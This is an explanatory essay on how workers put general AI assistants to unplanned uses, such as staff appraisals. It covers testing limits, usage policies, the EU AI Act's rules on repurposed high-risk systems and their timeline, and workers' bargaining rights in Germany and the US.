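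Some failures are missed in testing because they are rare. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 requests. A test of 3,000 requests has a 97 per cent chance of missing it, but if people send a million similar requests a day, the mistake will happen about ten times a day. The maker could find it with a larger test, but a larger test of the same kind will not reveal failures in a use that nobody thought to include, however common they are.

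Outside testers might think of some of these uses because they work in other places and jobs, but OpenAI's usage policy bans "unsolicited safety testing". Klyman cites a review of seven leading makers in which none fully exempted researchers from its usage rules, so researchers who looked for faults risked losing their accounts. Makers have reason to be wary, because someone looking for a model's weaknesses may intend to exploit them. Still, the ban largely lets OpenAI choose who tests its products.

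Makers can also study what people do after release. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers and academics, used automated classifiers to sort messages. By mid-2025, more than 70 per cent of messages were unrelated to paid work. Writing was the most common work request. In about two-thirds of all writing messages, people asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied, for instance by editing or translating it, rather than produce something new. OpenAI's later study of Codex found that people used the programming tool for legal and recruiting work.

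Such studies describe far more people than interviews can, but they cover only what passes through the maker's system, which excludes the use of downloaded models. The ChatGPT study covered only consumer accounts, not those employers had bought, so it missed much of the approved use at work. A classifier also sorts each message into categories the researchers chose, and may put a new use under an old heading. The team leader's summary would probably be classed as writing or analysis, with no record that it determined somebody's pay.

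### Changed purposes in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has to assign responsibility when somebody uses a system for a purpose its maker did not state. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is an organisation that uses it at work. A system's *intended purpose* is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This definition would have been hard to apply to the Bedouin's cassette players, which had a recording function that the marketing left out.

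The Act also recognises *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk must assess the dangers of such misuse and warn of them. After Koppel's study, for example, the maker of a medication scanner would struggle to claim that it could not foresee a nurse scanning a copied barcode on a doorjamb.

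Systems for hiring, promoting or evaluating workers generally count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), a deployer that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's obligations. If the association regularly uses the assistant to rank staff, and the assistant's maker never intended it for appraisals, the association may have to manage the risks, write technical documentation and assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, even though it only wrote a new prompt.

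The rule is easiest to apply when a system has one clear purpose. If a general assistant's sales material promises help with almost any task, it is hard to say that appraisals were outside the assistant's purpose. The Act's wording does not settle whether a single request changes a system's purpose, or whether the employer must have adopted the practice. It is also unclear who would be responsible if the team leader used her private account without permission.

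The original maker normally has to give the new provider the information and help it needs, unless the maker has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Makers therefore have a legal reason to write broad exclusions, even if they expect customers to ignore them.

The EU's AI Act will require employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and National Law Review reports that the high-risk rules for employment now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, describes the Act as applying in part until it takes full effect in 2028.

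| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with EU enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Duty to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on systems that make intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
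| High-risk rules for employment, including the duty to inform workers and the duties of those who change a system's purpose | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2028 |

The emotion ban may do little for the inspectors. The European Commission's guidelines limit it to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it would not cover guessing at motivation from chat messages. OpenAI's own ban has no such limit. On inferring emotions and on telling workers about appraisals, a maker's contract currently requires more than the AI Act does, though data protection law already requires employers to tell staff how they use their personal data. But a maker can rewrite its contract when it likes, and the inspectors are not a party to it.

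### What workers can negotiate

Workers in some countries have a formal say that does not depend on the maker. In Germany, employees can elect a works council, and the employer needs its agreement to introduce technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. The employer must also inform the council of plans to use AI.

A works council's say over AI tools depends on how much of their use the employer can see. In January 2024 the labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. Staff used it in a web browser through their own accounts, and the company had no access to what they typed, so the court found no monitoring for the council to decide on. The council would have had a much stronger claim if the company had bought accounts that recorded every request. An employer can therefore avoid negotiating over AI by leaving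 staff to use private accounts, but it then has the least control over confidential material.

The AI Act lets member states and collective agreements give workers more protection than it does. In the United States, workers rely more on union contracts. The Culinary Workers Union's five-year contracts with large Las Vegas casino companies, agreed in November 2023 and still in force, require employers to give notice of new technology that would affect jobs, train workers for the jobs it creates, and pay severance to workers who lose their jobs to it. The union can also bargain over technology that tracks workers' location or the messages they send one another, a protection the inspectors lack.

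These terms mostly protect workers from technology that an employer introduces. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with film and television companies, which ran until May 2026, also covered writers' own use of AI. A company could not require writers to use AI software, and it had to tell them when material it gave them came from generative AI. Writers could choose to use AI software if the company agreed.

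Employers have good reasons to want workers to ask permission before using a general-purpose AI system in a new way. A worker may put a client's secrets into a public chatbot, or make an unchecked promise on the company's behalf. Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a team leader's new use of a general assistant could also make her employer responsible for a provider's duties. Before then, the employer could lose access to the model if its maker judges that the request broke its usage policy. Klyman thinks these policies influence companies more than individuals because companies take legal risk more seriously. If so, makers depend on employers for much of their control over how workers use the models.

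Workers want latitude because they know the job and the director usually doesn't. Zeta's managers accepted this when they let specialists vary the procedure for logging calls. Workers who have to ask before each new use will often not bother, or will secretly use a private account. The employer then can't see either the useful or the risky uses.

An employer can set limits on an assistant and still let workers find their own uses for it. It can restrict which records the assistant can open, require a person to make any decision that affects somebody's pay, job or home, and let staff experiment with other uses. The team leader could then draft a rota, compare repair costs or rewrite a difficult email with the assistant without asking anyone. Before using it to compare inspectors, she would have to tell them, and she would have to give the inspector with the short reports a chance to explain.
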